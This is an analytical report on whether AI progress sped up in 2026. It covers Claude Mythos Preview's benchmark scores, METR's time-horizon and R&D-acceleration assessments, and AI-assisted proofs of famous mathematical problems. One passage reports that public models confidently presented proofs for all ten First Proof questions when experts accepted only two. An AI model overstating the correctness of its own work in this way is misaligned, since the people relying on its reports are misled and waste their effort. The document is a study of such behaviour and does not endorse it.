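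Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calculates that horizons extrapolated from METR's chart of test results are 33 to 41 times as long as those on OpenAI's and Google's own work. Models could therefore keep doubling their horizons on verifiable tasks while people still make most of the decisions that set the pace of research. Matt Putz, one of METR's researchers, expects trends in judgement to remain difficult to establish. There are few tests of judgement, and people have to score the answers.

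## Claude Mythos Preview in spring 2026: one model above the trend

METR's old task collection reached its limit with Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026 and offered only to selected organisations because of its skill at hacking. Claude Opus 4.6 had come out two months earlier, and on Anthropic's own index the new model looked like about six months of progress. Some observers asked whether AI progress had tripled in speed.

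### Three measurements of one model

Anthropic's index, the AECI, works like the Epoch Capabilities Index but adds hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. In the model's system card, the report on testing that accompanies a release, Anthropic plotted the scores of its own record-setting models and fitted two lines that meet at a bend. It tried the bend at each of the three models before Mythos Preview, and the later line was between 1.86 and 4.3 times as steep as the earlier one. The pace rose from 15.5 points a year to 28.8 with the bend at Opus 4.5, and from 15.7 to 67.4 with the bend at Opus 4.6, though the 67.4 figure depends on a single new model.

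Anthropic warned that the score had wide error bars. Most of its benchmarks had become too easy to measure Mythos Preview precisely, and a different reasonable selection would have raised or lowered the score. Anthropic also said it did not know whether the steeper trend would continue.

Claude Mythos Preview looked close to the trend on Epoch AI's scale. Epoch AI had not yet published a score, so outsiders converted Anthropic's figures and got about 161. Epoch AI's straight-line trend since 2024 gives about 159 for the day of the announcement, and a typical score is uncertain by two or three points. Benjamin Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, thought even 161 was slightly too high, because Anthropic had anchored its scale to the wrong version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

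The two trend lines run through different models, which explains the disagreement between the indices better than their different benchmarks do. Anthropic's line includes only its own models, while Epoch AI's follows the record across all companies. Anthropic had been behind that record, so a model that caught up would be far above Anthropic's line and close to Epoch AI's. Todd suspected that the indices disagreed because Anthropic's contains more programming and Epoch AI's more mathematics. But the figure of 161 came from Anthropic's scores, so it also reflects Anthropic's choice of benchmarks.

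METR tested an early version of the model and in May estimated its 50% time horizon at 16 hours or more, with a 95% interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. The Decoder reported that only five of the 228 tasks were 16 hours or longer. The result was on trend, since Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours, which would grow to 17 in two months at one doubling every four months. Donahue (2026), in *How Long Can Claude Mythos Work Alone?*, had predicted a 16-hour horizon before the test, based on how index scores and horizons had moved together in 14 earlier reasoning models. Todd used the model's score on Anthropic's index in a similar way and expected about 40 hours. METR's interval contains both predictions. It spans 2.7 doublings, or about eleven months of progress at that rate, and its lower end is below the estimate for Opus 4.6.

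### Todd's four explanations

Todd, who wrote before METR's result came out, thought Mythos Preview probably was ahead of the trend on programming tasks. He considered four possible reasons:

- **Chance or catching up.** One score is uncertain, and Anthropic had been behind on Epoch AI's index.
- **An unusually large training run.** Mythos Preview cost about five times as much to use as its predecessor, which suggested a model about five times as large. Anthropic would then have brought future progress forward, and could not keep increasing its spending at that rate.
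- **General skill at long tasks.** If better planning and error correction carry over to ever longer tasks, as some expected of METR's time horizons, the faster progress should continue.
- **AI speeding up research.** Anthropic's researchers might have become so productive with AI that they made progress three times as fast, which would be the beginning of takeoff.

He thought the most plausible explanations were a large training run and either chance or catching up, but he ruled nothing out. The training run may not have been unusually large for the industry. Ryan Greenblatt guessed that it used about 10²⁷ arithmetic operations, roughly what the industry's long-term trend would predict, although that may still have been an unusual step for Anthropic. Catching up explains why the model was far above Anthropic's trend line, but not how Anthropic caught up so quickly.

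A reader of Todd's essay objected to the idea of general skill at long tasks. A junior programmer who becomes good at projects lasting a few weeks is not automatically as good as a senior one at planning and guiding a years-long project. Longer projects may require abilities that people do not learn from shorter ones.

Todd's case against AI speeding up research rested on arithmetic. The models that could have helped build Mythos Preview were its predecessors, and in February the median estimate among Anthropic's researchers was that Opus 4.6 made them twice as productive. For Mythos Preview itself, their average estimate was about four times. Todd distrusted such estimates because METR had found that software engineers greatly overestimated how much AI helped them. For Mythos Preview he preferred Greenblatt's estimate of 1.6 times. Since research also needs computing power, even that uplift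 would make AI progress only about 1.2 times as fast, far short of three times, and the older models had presumably helped less. As a check, he judged that Opus 4.6 could automate less than half of a researcher's work. Even if the automated work took no time, output could not double, because the rest would take as long as before.

Anthropic reached the same conclusion with more direct evidence. It interviewed the people behind the advances it could identify and found that they had made them without significant help from AI. It also estimated that doubling the pace of progress would take roughly ten times the uplift its staff had reported for Mythos Preview. When Anthropic looked into several early reports that the model had made a major research contribution on its own, the contributions turned out to be smaller than reported. In some cases, a person had specified the approach and the model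 had reliably carried it out.

The interviews are the strongest part of this evidence and the hardest for outsiders to assess. Anthropic kept the details confidential, though it shared more of them with outside reviewers. It was also judging whether its own model had crossed a threshold in its own safety policy. It acknowledged that it was less confident in its conclusion than it had been for any earlier model.

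### What one point does to a trend

Todd remarked that a single data point should barely change the best estimate of a trend. An invented series shows why. Suppose that a company releases 13 models two months apart. The first 12 lie exactly on a line that rises 14 points a year, or 2.33 points from one release to the next, and the thirteenth is 4 points above the line. It has gained 6.33 points in two months, so the pace between the last two releases is

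6.33 × 6 = 38 points a year

A straight line refitted to all 13 models has a slope of

14 + (4 × 6 ÷ 182) × 6 = 14.8 points a year

In the second formula, 4 is the gap in points. The thirteenth model is 6 releases away from the middle of the series, and 182 is the sum of the squares of all 13 such distances. The final 6 converts a rise per release into a rise per year.

On the same data, the first method shows progress at nearly three times the old pace, and the second shows almost no change. The first is very sensitive to error. If scores are typically off by two points, the pace between two neighbouring releases is typically off by about 17 points a year. The second can miss a real change in pace, because 12 old scores keep the line from getting much steeper.

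More releases help. The table gives the slope of the refitted line, in points a year, for three ways the series might continue.

| Models released | Later models return to the old line | Later models stay 4 points above it | Each later model is another 4 points above it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | 14.8 | 14.8 | 14.8 |
| 14 | 14.6 | 15.3 | 16.0 |
| 15 | 14.4 | 15.5 | 17.3 |
| 16 | 14.3 | 15.7 | 18.6 |

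Even if the pace has jumped to 38 points a year, refitting the trend after three more releases gives a slope of only 18.6. An analyst who suspects a change should therefore look at the recent models separately. From the twelfth model to the sixteenth, the pace is 14 points a year if the later models returned to the line, 20 if they stayed 4 points above it, and 38 if they kept pulling away. Over those eight months, errors of two points make the pace uncertain by about 4 points a year, which is precise enough to recognise 38 but hardly enough to tell 20 from 14.

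We should also expect disappointment after an exceptional score, because people single out the highest scores, which are the most likely to have benefited from luck. If half of the 4-point gap was luck, the next model will on average be only 2 points above the line. That is a gain of 0.33 points in two months, or 2 points a year, and people will report that progress has stalled. Statisticians call this regression to the mean, and it happens even when the underlying rate never changes.

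### What later evidence showed

Todd named five things to watch over the following three months: the model's 80% time horizon, the next one or two major releases, Anthropic's revenue, better estimates of labour uplift, and the price of computing power.

He expected an 80% horizon of about six hours, which would again have meant six months of progress in two. METR's headline result in May, for the 50% horizon, was too imprecise to distinguish his forecast from the old trend. METR did not measure the next major models, Claude Opus 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, on the same tasks. Later evidence suggests that 40 hours was too high for the 50% horizon. GPT-6 Astra reached about 40 hours in September on METR's extended collection, so if Mythos Preview had already reached that level in April, the frontier would not have advanced for five months. A horizon of 16 hours in April, doubling every 3.6 months,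 would reach 42 hours by September. The two collections contain different tasks, so this is only a rough check.

The next releases were close to the trend. Claude Opus 4.7 came out nine days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. On Anthropic's index, it was 1.0 point above the line through the earlier models, compared with 5.8 points for Mythos Preview. But Opus 4.7 was cheaper and less capable than Mythos Preview, and Anthropic had had little time to use Mythos Preview in building it.

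Claude Mythos 5, in June, was a better test. METR (2026) ran it on 38 of its hardest software tasks, and it solved some that no public model METR had previously tried could solve. METR still considered the results consistent with "a roughly on-trend capability advancement". On Epoch AI's index, Claude Fable 5, the general-use version of the same model, scored about one point above the trend line. If Mythos Preview really was at 161 in April, the frontier had risen by only about 1.5 points in two months, the kind of slowdown that regression to the mean would produce.

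The June release also bears on the theory of an unusually large training run. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) lists a price of $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, twice the price of Opus 4.6 and well under half that of Mythos Preview. Within two months, Anthropic was selling a better model for much less. Prices reflect profit margins as well as model size, but sustaining the advance does not seem to require exceptional spending.

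Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1, released in September, described the model's ability to speed up the company's research as "in line with current trends", and added that METR's findings were consistent with this. METR (2026) had relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, so its agreement was only partly independent. The record rose clearly above Epoch AI's trend line only in the autumn, with GPT-6 Astra and then Claude Fable 5.2. METR (2026) called Mythos 5.2, which shares its underlying model with Fable 5.2, "a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks".

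Todd asked whether Anthropic's revenue would keep growing about tenfold a year or slow to OpenAI's three- to fourfold. In the third quarter of 2026, its revenue was twelve times that of a year earlier. But Fortune reported in November, citing a securities filing, that revenue had grown only about 47% from the second quarter, after growing about 144% the quarter before. At 47% a quarter, revenue would grow 4.7-fold a year, much closer to OpenAI's rate.

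Several estimates of labour uplift appeared, but they did not converge. In May, METR (2026) criticised a staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report for its small sample, coarse questions and framing, and concluded that it provided little evidence about the level of risk. METR also surveyed 349 technical workers, who thought AI had raised the value of their work by a factor of 1.4 to 2 at the median, but METR was suspicious of that figure. In July, Kwa (2026) reported that Anthropic's contributors were merging eight times as much code a day as in 2021–2024. Every economic model he tried implied that coding agents alone had more than doubled what a researcher achieves. He assumed that a line of code was worth as much as before, and some of his colleagues at METR disagreed with his conclusion.

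The price of computing power rose 30% in the four months before Todd wrote, after years of typically falling about 30% annually. He thought a lasting rise might show that AI work was becoming more valuable. In November, Anthropic blamed its third-quarter operating loss mainly on expensive short-term computing contracts, which suggests that computing power was still scarce. But prices also rise when more customers use existing models, so rising prices are weak evidence about the pace of research.

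### What waiting cost

Todd concluded that it was too early to tell, and he was right on the evidence he had, because chance, catching up or a real change of pace could each have produced the same score. The score was still some evidence of acceleration. Someone who had given acceleration a 10% chance, and thought a result this high was three times as likely if progress had sped up as if it hadn't, should have moved to 25%. That justified more concern and closer measurement, but not an announcement that takeoff had begun.

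The summer's results would have cast doubt on that announcement if someone had made it in April. The June model was roughly on trend, and by mid-August the record was two points below Epoch AI's trend line. Then in November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic's models had been improving about twice as fast since October 2025. If so, progress had already been faster for six months when Mythos Preview appeared, and the model's high score partly reflected this. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, responded that this was "what has been obviously happening", though the summer's data had not made it obvious.

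Todd's doubts about the cause held up better than his suspicion that the jump was temporary. METR thought factors other than AI had probably influenced the late-2025 acceleration, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

METR's assessment came seven months after Mythos Preview was announced. At a doubled pace, that is about fourteen months of progress at the old rate. The delay also left people planning for the wrong dates. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, called the size of AI's contribution "very unexpected". The most bullish of them had given a 50% chance that AI able to replace a company's human researchers would arrive before 2029. After METR's assessment, all of them expected it in 2027. Anyone who had waited for clearer evidence before preparing had lost those seven months, and now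 had at least a year less than the earlier forecast implied.

Some of that delay was avoidable, because evidence could have come from sources other than new releases. METR's staff began their work inside Anthropic on 12 August, four months after the announcement of Mythos Preview, and finished eleven weeks later. If they had started in May, they would have had fewer models to study, but by midsummer they could have examined how much of Anthropic's research was being done by AI.

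## Famous mathematical problems solved by AI, 2025–2026

In October 2025, Kevin Weil, a vice-president at OpenAI, announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open Erdős problems and made progress on eleven others. The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős posed more than a thousand of these problems, and Thomas Bloom of the University of Manchester runs the website that tracks them. Bloom replied that "open" on his site meant only that he did not know of a solution. GPT-5 had found published papers he had missed, and Weil deleted the post.

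Searching the literature that well is useful, but it does not show that a model can find a proof of its own. Evidence of that came seven months later, on 20 May 2026, when OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. De Toffoli and Duede's *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* notes that the conjecture had been open for 80 years. Results on more famous problems soon followed.

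| Date in 2026 | Result | Who announced it |
|---|---|---|
| 20 May | Disproof of the unit distance conjecture | OpenAI |
| 19 July | Counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in three dimensions | Levent Alpöge, using Claude |
| 1 August | Ten results in mathematics and theoretical computer science | OpenAI |
| 8 September | Navier–Stokes problem, on the equations of fluid flow | OpenAI |
| 6 October | Full or partial solutions to 372 open problems | OpenAI |
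| 26 October | Local smoothing conjecture | OpenAI |
| 20 November | Riemann hypothesis | Alpöge, using Claude |
| 23 November | Linear-time algorithm for minimum spanning trees | Three computer scientists, using GPT-6.2 Astra |

### What the AI did and what people did

According to the local smoothing conjecture, which Christopher Sogge proposed in 1991, waves can focus sharply only for brief periods, so at a typical moment they are much less focused than at the worst one. The conjecture implies two others that are central to analysis, Stein's restriction conjecture and the Kakeya conjecture, which is about how little room one needs to turn a needle. Mathematicians had proved special cases of these conjectures, including local smoothing in two dimensions in 2019 and Kakeya in three dimensions in 2025.

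OpenAI's model proved local smoothing in every dimension. *OpenAI 宣布斩获三项重大科学突破，涉及数学猜想、计算机算法及千禧年难题* (杨, 2026) reports that the key step was to construct a new auxiliary differential equation. OpenAI had the proof on 18 October and, a day later, a version in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. Most of the human work came afterwards. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* describes the company's manuscripts as "a form of raw research data" and says the company asked outside experts to organise groups to make sense of them.

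The Riemann hypothesis concerns the zeta function, whose zeros determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. The zeros that matter all have a real part between 0 and 1, and the hypothesis is that the real part is always exactly 1/2. In August, an employee at Anthropic challenged Claude to prove it. Claude failed, but it raised the known minimum share of these zeros that obey the hypothesis from 41.6% to 67.2%. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* said the problem was "no closer to being solved than it was a week ago".

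On 6 October, OpenAI published a proof that no zero of the Riemann zeta function has a real part above 7/8. For primes below 10¹⁶, this limits the error in the standard estimate of how many there are to roughly 10¹⁴, whereas the full Riemann hypothesis would limit it to roughly 10⁸. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) quotes the number theorist Frank Calegari, who called the 7/8 bound an intermediate result that "no one ever imagined would be proved without also getting RH". Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) notes that experts have worked through this proof, unlike most other recent AI proofs.

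The full proof arrived six weeks later. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, as writing that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". This implies that he contributed more at earlier stages, but not how much. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, and independent mathematicians confirmed it within a day using several checking programs, according to *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (Williams, 2026). Alpöge also tried to produce a readable version, which ran to more than 250,000 pages. *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* (Romero, 2026) quotes him describing it as an "unreadable travesty of slop".

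Alessandro Maria Masullo had written a 900-page draft proof of the same hypothesis without AI and shown it to colleagues months earlier. Mathematicians are still checking the draft. If it is correct, humans reached the result at about the same time as AI, and the AI proof would be weaker evidence that AI has moved far beyond human mathematicians.

The minimum spanning tree problem asks for the set of links with the lowest total weight that connects every point in a network. Computer scientists had sought for decades a deterministic algorithm for it whose running time grows in proportion to the size of the network. Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted one. They wrote that GPT-6.2 Astra had generated all the main ideas with very little intellectual help. Their own part was to verify, simplify and clarify the argument.

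People contributed more to the Navier–Stokes result, at least indirectly. According to Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026), Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University were working on a rival proof at the time, using a research programme that Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had begun. Finishing a proof after people have found a promising route is very difficult, but it does not show that the model could have found the route itself.

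### Missing denominators

In a lecture at the 2026 International Congress of Mathematicians, Terence Tao of the University of California, Los Angeles, explained why such results are poor evidence about AI's success rate. *FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, lists his reasons: companies announce successes but not failures, often leave out the cost and the amount of human guidance, and may not know how much of a solution was already in the literature. Announcing only successes creates a selection effect, because the same ten solutions could come from twelve attempts or from 5,000.

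Tao had said in an interview in March that AI tools solved perhaps one or two per cent of the Erdős problems on which people tried them. That is a low rate, but with more than 600 problems open, it would produce about six to thirteen solutions, enough for a steady run of headlines. A few other sources give the number of problems attempted:

| Problems and AI system | Attempted | Succeeded | Rate |
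|---|---|---|---|
| Varied problems, AlphaEvolve (2025) | 67 | 23 | 34% |
| First Proof, public models (February 2026) | 10 | 2 | 20% |
| OpenAI's August results | About 500, by rumour | 10 | 2% |
| OpenAI's October results, full solutions only | About 4,000 | About 234 | 6% |
| FrontierMath Erdős, GPT-6 Astra | 68 | 2 | 3% |

AlphaEvolve is a Google DeepMind system that improves computer programs by trial and selection. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) reports that it slightly improved on the best known solutions to 23 problems, matched them on 36 and fell short on the other eight. First Proof is a set of ten research questions whose answers had been found but not yet published, so no model could look them up. The Sociable reports that public models confidently offered proofs for all ten and that experts accepted two. OpenAI thought an internal model had solved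 six, with some help from human experts, but mathematicians soon found possible gaps in at least one of those proofs.

The claim that OpenAI made 500 attempts to get its August results is an unconfirmed rumour, which theHigherGeometer (2026) repeated on a social network for mathematicians. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* does not give the number of attempts. It puts the cost of finding the solutions at roughly $2,000 in total, although Willison (2026) took this to mean less than $2,000 for each problem and pointed out that OpenAI had not counted failures. If the rumour is right and failed attempts cost as much as successful ones, each solution cost 50 times its announced cost once failures are counted. That is $10,000 if the $2,000 covered all ten problems, and up to $100,000 if it covered one.

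OpenAI was more open in October. In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, it promised statistics on attempted problems and estimated that the average result took the equivalent of three hours of computation by ChatGPT Pro. Leech and colleagues put the cost of this computation very roughly at $100 to $1,000. Of the 372 problems, OpenAI counted 63% as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases. By 10 October, it had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14.

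Without the number of attempts, it is also hard to judge how fast progress has been. The number of problems on OpenAI's list rose from 10 to 372 in about two months, a 37-fold increase. If the rumour about August is right, this combines an eightfold rise in attempts with a 4.7-fold rise in the share that produced a result, from 2% to 9%. Most of the increase would then have come from trying more problems, and even the higher success rate may reflect easier problems in October.

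The falling success rates in the table don't show that AI got worse. AlphaEvolve only had to improve slightly on a known solution, while OpenAI's model had to prove or disprove conjectures. Comparing success rates across problem sets is therefore as misleading as counting solutions.

FrontierMath Erdős avoids this by giving every model the same 68 problems, the same tools and a budget of $300 per problem. GPT-6 Astra solved 3% of them and four other models solved none. Bloom chose the problems for their difficulty and interest from those still open in August 2026, after AI had already solved some of the Erdős problems, so the set leaves out the ones that AI found easiest. This helps explain why the results seem low compared with the achievements of the autumn. The 3% figure understates what AI could do with the original list, just as an announcement of successes overstates it. The benchmark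 will be most useful later, when new models attempt the same problems.

### How steady improvement can look like an explosion

Suppose there are 1,000 open problems, most of them of similar difficulty. The share that AI can solve then follows the logistic curve behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, here with a steepness of 1:

share solved = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−x))

Here x is the AI's ability minus the average difficulty of the problems. In the table, x rises by 1 each quarter, so ability grows at a constant rate.

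| Quarter | x | Solved in total | Newly solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −5 | 7 | |
| 2 | −4 | 18 | 11 |
| 3 | −3 | 47 | 29 |
| 4 | −2 | 119 | 72 |
| 5 | −1 | 269 | 150 |
| 6 | 0 | 500 | 231 |
| 7 | 1 | 731 | 231 |
| 8 | 2 | 881 | 150 |
| 9 | 3 | 953 | 72 |

For more than the first year, the number of new solutions at least doubles every quarter. Anyone who followed only the solutions would see exponential growth and might conclude that AI had started to improve itself. In the sixth and seventh quarters, AI solves almost 18 problems a week. By the ninth quarter, few problems of that difficulty would be left, so the same observer would say that progress had stalled.

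When many problems are within reach at once, several will often be solved in the same week. This helps to explain the week in November that Bauschard (2026), in *We Are Already Entering the Singularity*, takes as a sign that the singularity is beginning. In six days, an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis appeared, Anthropic and OpenAI posted rival proofs of a 47-year-old conjecture in complexity theory five hours apart, and a physicist proposed a theory of quantum gravity that he had worked on with GPT-6 Astra. The timing of the rival proofs also fits this explanation, since companies with equally capable models should become able to solve the same problem at about the same time.

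FrontierMath's hardest tier, Tier 4, gives real figures. The best score was about 5% when Epoch AI launched it in July 2025, and GPT-6 Astra reached 97.6% in September 2026. In log odds, the scale on which equal gains in ability count equally, the two scores are

ln(5 ÷ 95) = −2.94 and ln(97.6 ÷ 2.4) = 3.71

The gain is 6.65 in 14 months, or 5.7 a year. That is fast, but two scores cannot show whether progress sped up. At a constant rate, the score would have passed 50% in mid-January 2026, and most of its visible rise would have come in the months around that date.

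Both log odds are imprecise. If the final set contained 42 problems, a score of 97.6% means the model missed one. Missing two would have given 95.2% and log odds of 3.0, while a perfect score would have made the log odds infinite. The first score also came before the June revision, which dealt with errors in 42% of the problems, and the second came after it. If nobody could have answered the faulty problems, the first score was really 5 ÷ 58, or 8.6%, with log odds of −2.36.

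The revision would matter more for a score from the middle of the period. If a model had scored 30% on the old version in January 2026, that would equal 52% of the sound problems, which is close to what steady progress would predict. Without the correction, the 30% would be well below the steady path, and the later scores would seem to show acceleration. Only rerunning the older models on the revised problems could show whether progress accelerated.

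### Why the results still amount to a trend

The logistic explanation works for problems of similar difficulty, but the problems AI has solved range from high-school competition questions to the Riemann hypothesis. *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026) reports that in 2023 a leading model could not reliably add four-digit numbers, and in 2024 one could barely solve high-school competition problems. In 2025 models reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Early in 2026 they solved Erdős problems that perhaps nobody had seriously attempted, and in September OpenAI solved Navier–Stokes in 88 hours. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) adds the Riemann hypothesis, which AI solved 16 months after the Olympiad result.

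If problems vary widely in difficulty, an AI whose ability grows steadily will progress to harder ones at a steady pace. Going from Olympiad problems to the Riemann hypothesis in 16 months means that ability has grown very quickly, however many problems lie at each level. Crossing a threshold where many problems cluster can sharply increase the number of solutions, but it doesn't enable a weak model to solve a much harder problem.

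Selection is also a poor explanation for the hardest results. The Clay Mathematics Institute's list of seven Millennium Prize Problems has been fixed since 2000. Mathematicians solved one of them in the quarter-century before September 2026. AI then played a major part in solving two of the remaining six in ten and a half weeks. Physicists are reviewing a proof that OpenAI put forward in October related to a third, the Yang–Mills problem in particle physics. Even if the companies tried every problem on the list, a success rate of two in six is remarkable.

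Rising spending does not explain everything either. Leech and colleagues note that the October results cost too little to have used swarms of 10,000 AI agents, as OpenAI had done before. The exception was the proof about the 7/8 limit, which OpenAI said did not come from the standard procedure. Hundreds of other results cost less than a mathematician's weekly salary.

Mathematics is therefore a clear case of rapid progress, but it is harder to tell whether that progress has accelerated. Ten months passed between Olympiad gold and the unit distance conjecture, less than four between that and Navier–Stokes, and about two and a half between Navier–Stokes and Riemann. These shrinking gaps would show acceleration if the steps were equally large, but there is no standard measure of mathematical difficulty. A problem can stay open for a long time because it is hard or because few people have worked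 on it, and its fame reflects its importance as much as its difficulty.

The August attempt on the Riemann hypothesis shows how unreliable estimates of AI's distance from a proof are. Scientific American had good reason to think that a better bound on the share of zeros brought a full proof no closer, yet the proof came only three months later. Bauschard calls this gap "the real headline", but it is stronger evidence that the proof was a surprise than that AI progress accelerated. No one knew in August how far AI still had to go, so how fast it covered that distance is also unknown.

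A better measure would rate problems before AI attempts them. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* does this by sorting a collection of open problems by how much mathematicians would care about a solution. A "solid result" would please a strong researcher in the field, while a "breakthrough" is something the median mathematician in any field would want to know about. The categories measure importance and are only a rough guide to difficulty. But because they are fixed in advance, readers will be able to compare the dates when AI first solves a problem in each category.

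### From mathematics to AI research

Patel published his essay a week before the Riemann proof. Earlier in the year he would have guessed that superintelligence was most of a decade away, but he now expects it by 2030. He thinks AI is at most a couple of years from matching the best human AI researchers, and AI's results in mathematics are a large part of his reason.

Patel's argument depends on how current models succeed. They are extremely persistent and can connect ideas from many neighbouring fields, which lets them solve well-defined problems that specialists have left unsolved. Toby Ord objects that mathematics is more than proof, and that there is "very little evidence that they can ask powerful questions" or open up new fields. Patel accepts this but argues that if AI can solve a Millennium Prize Problem without those abilities, it can also do a great deal in AI research without them.

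Patel also thinks AI research needs those abilities less than mathematics does. Mathematicians want to understand why a theorem is true, and a list of settled conjectures is worth little to them without the ideas behind it. AI companies mainly want training methods that work, whether or not anyone can explain them. A common complaint about the Riemann proof therefore supports Patel's view. De Toffoli and Duede argue that proofs nobody can understand give no insight, and the mathematician Kevin Buzzard remarked that "we don't even know why the theorem is true". A company that found an equally mysterious way to halve the cost of training would still use it at once.

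Patel's example is the transformer, the design behind modern language models, which Google researchers introduced in 2017. He reports AI researcher Sholto Douglas's argument that people could have invented it two years earlier because the main ingredients already existed. An AI that tirelessly combined known ideas might therefore have found it sooner. Testing the idea would have taken little computing power, since the larger of the original models trained in three and a half days on eight graphics chips.

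But the transformer example also leaves out the failed attempts. We know in hindsight which ingredients to combine. A researcher in 2015 would have seen many other combinations that looked just as promising, and most of them would have failed. The example shows that a valuable discovery was within reach, but not how many experiments it would have taken to find it.

That number matters because experiments are less decisive than proofs. Suppose an AI produces 500 proposals, of which ten are good. In mathematics, Lean would accept the ten valid proofs and reject the rest. In AI research, an experiment might detect 80% of real improvements but also pass 5% of useless ideas. Testing all 500 proposals would then select eight good ideas and about 25 bad ones. Repeating the experiment on those 33 would leave about six good ideas and one bad one.

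The search still works, but it takes about 530 experiments. These would cost about half a million dollars at $1,000 each, which a large company could easily afford, but more than half a billion at $1 million each. Whether AI can search through training methods as it searches through proofs therefore depends on how small an experiment can be and still predict what happens in a full-sized model.

Time matters too, because later ideas often depend on earlier results. A model that checks a step of a proof every five minutes can complete more than 1,000 checks in a row in the 88 hours OpenAI's model spent on Navier–Stokes. If each check were a week-long training experiment, the same sequence would take 20 years. Companies can run many experiments at once, but this does not help when each one depends on the last.

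Some AI research resembles mathematics in that results are easy to check. A program that makes chips do the same calculation faster is easy to verify and quick to time, so AI should improve such software rapidly. But a theoretical improvement may have no practical use. Bauschard cites an October proof by OpenAI that lowers the exponent of matrix multiplication, the basic operation of modern AI, from about 2.37 to 2.25. For matrices with 10,000 rows and columns, the lower exponent alone would reduce the number of operations threefold. However, the exponent leaves out fixed overheads, which are so large in the methods behind earlier records that nobody uses them. The proof is a major theorem, but it may never make AI faster.

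The First Proof questions offer some evidence from mathematics about how AI performs on work that computers cannot easily check. They called for complete arguments in ordinary mathematical language, and OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) acknowledges that correctness was hard to establish without experts. Public models expressed confidence in ten proofs, but only two were correct. A research team that acted on all ten would have wasted most of its effort, so people need to check the work of an AI that can't recognise its own mistakes.

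By October the record looked much better. OpenAI's release included complete Lean certificates for only 42% of the problems, but OpenAI withdrew or repaired just 17 proofs in the first four days. Four days is too short for mathematicians to read hundreds of papers, so they may still find more errors. The October model could also omit its failures, while the First Proof figure covers every question. The comparison suggests that models have become better at judging their own proofs, but it doesn't show how much better.

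There is some reason to expect such skills to spread. In Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI’s IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math*, OpenAI's Olympiad team said in 2025 that its gold-medal model relied on general techniques, including some for tasks that are hard to verify. People rather than Lean graded the model's solutions. But a written proof contains everything a reader needs to judge it, while someone may have to spend weeks testing a research idea to learn its value. In METR's tests of judgement, models improved at designing evaluations but still produced nothing useful, which suggests that they are much weaker at this kind of work than at proof.

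Patel's argument is therefore strongest for the parts of AI research with quick and reliable feedback, such as writing faster code and testing changes on small models. If those parts account for most of the work, rapid progress in mathematics is a good preview of progress in AI research. But AI could solve every remaining Millennium Prize Problem and still speed up its own development only modestly if that development depends mainly on large experiments and on choosing which to run.

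## METR's assessment of the pace of progress at Anthropic, autumn 2026

Measuring how much AI speeds up its own development takes data from inside a company that builds AI, since solved conjectures cannot show this. Until recently, the public got such data mainly from the companies themselves. On 5 November 2026, METR published an outside assessment of Anthropic, concluding that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before and that AI was probably the main reason the faster pace had continued. The evidence for the first conclusion is much easier to examine than the evidence for the second.

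### Eleven weeks inside the company

Anthropic invited METR to do the study while preparing to sell shares to the public (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*). On 12 September, partway through the study, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay urging the industry to improve its models more slowly. The study lasted eleven weeks, and METR's team was equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, so the work totalled roughly half a year for one person. The team held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training computation, staff numbers and the use of AI. The data covered unreleased models and included Anthropic's own analyses of how much AI sped up its work. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free access to its models.

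*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) points out that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models. METR relied largely on records that Anthropic supplied. According to Bot Mutiny, Anthropic also dropped a planned check midway through the assessment, which would have examined how it divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer.

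Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the published text, and METR could disclose that this had happened and whether its findings depended on the missing material. METR reported that Anthropic had redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative", including key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic described the redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other ...". This is believable, since a competitor would learn a lot from such figures, but outsiders would need the same figures to check whether AI caused the speed-up.

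### How much faster

METR's main public measurement uses the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

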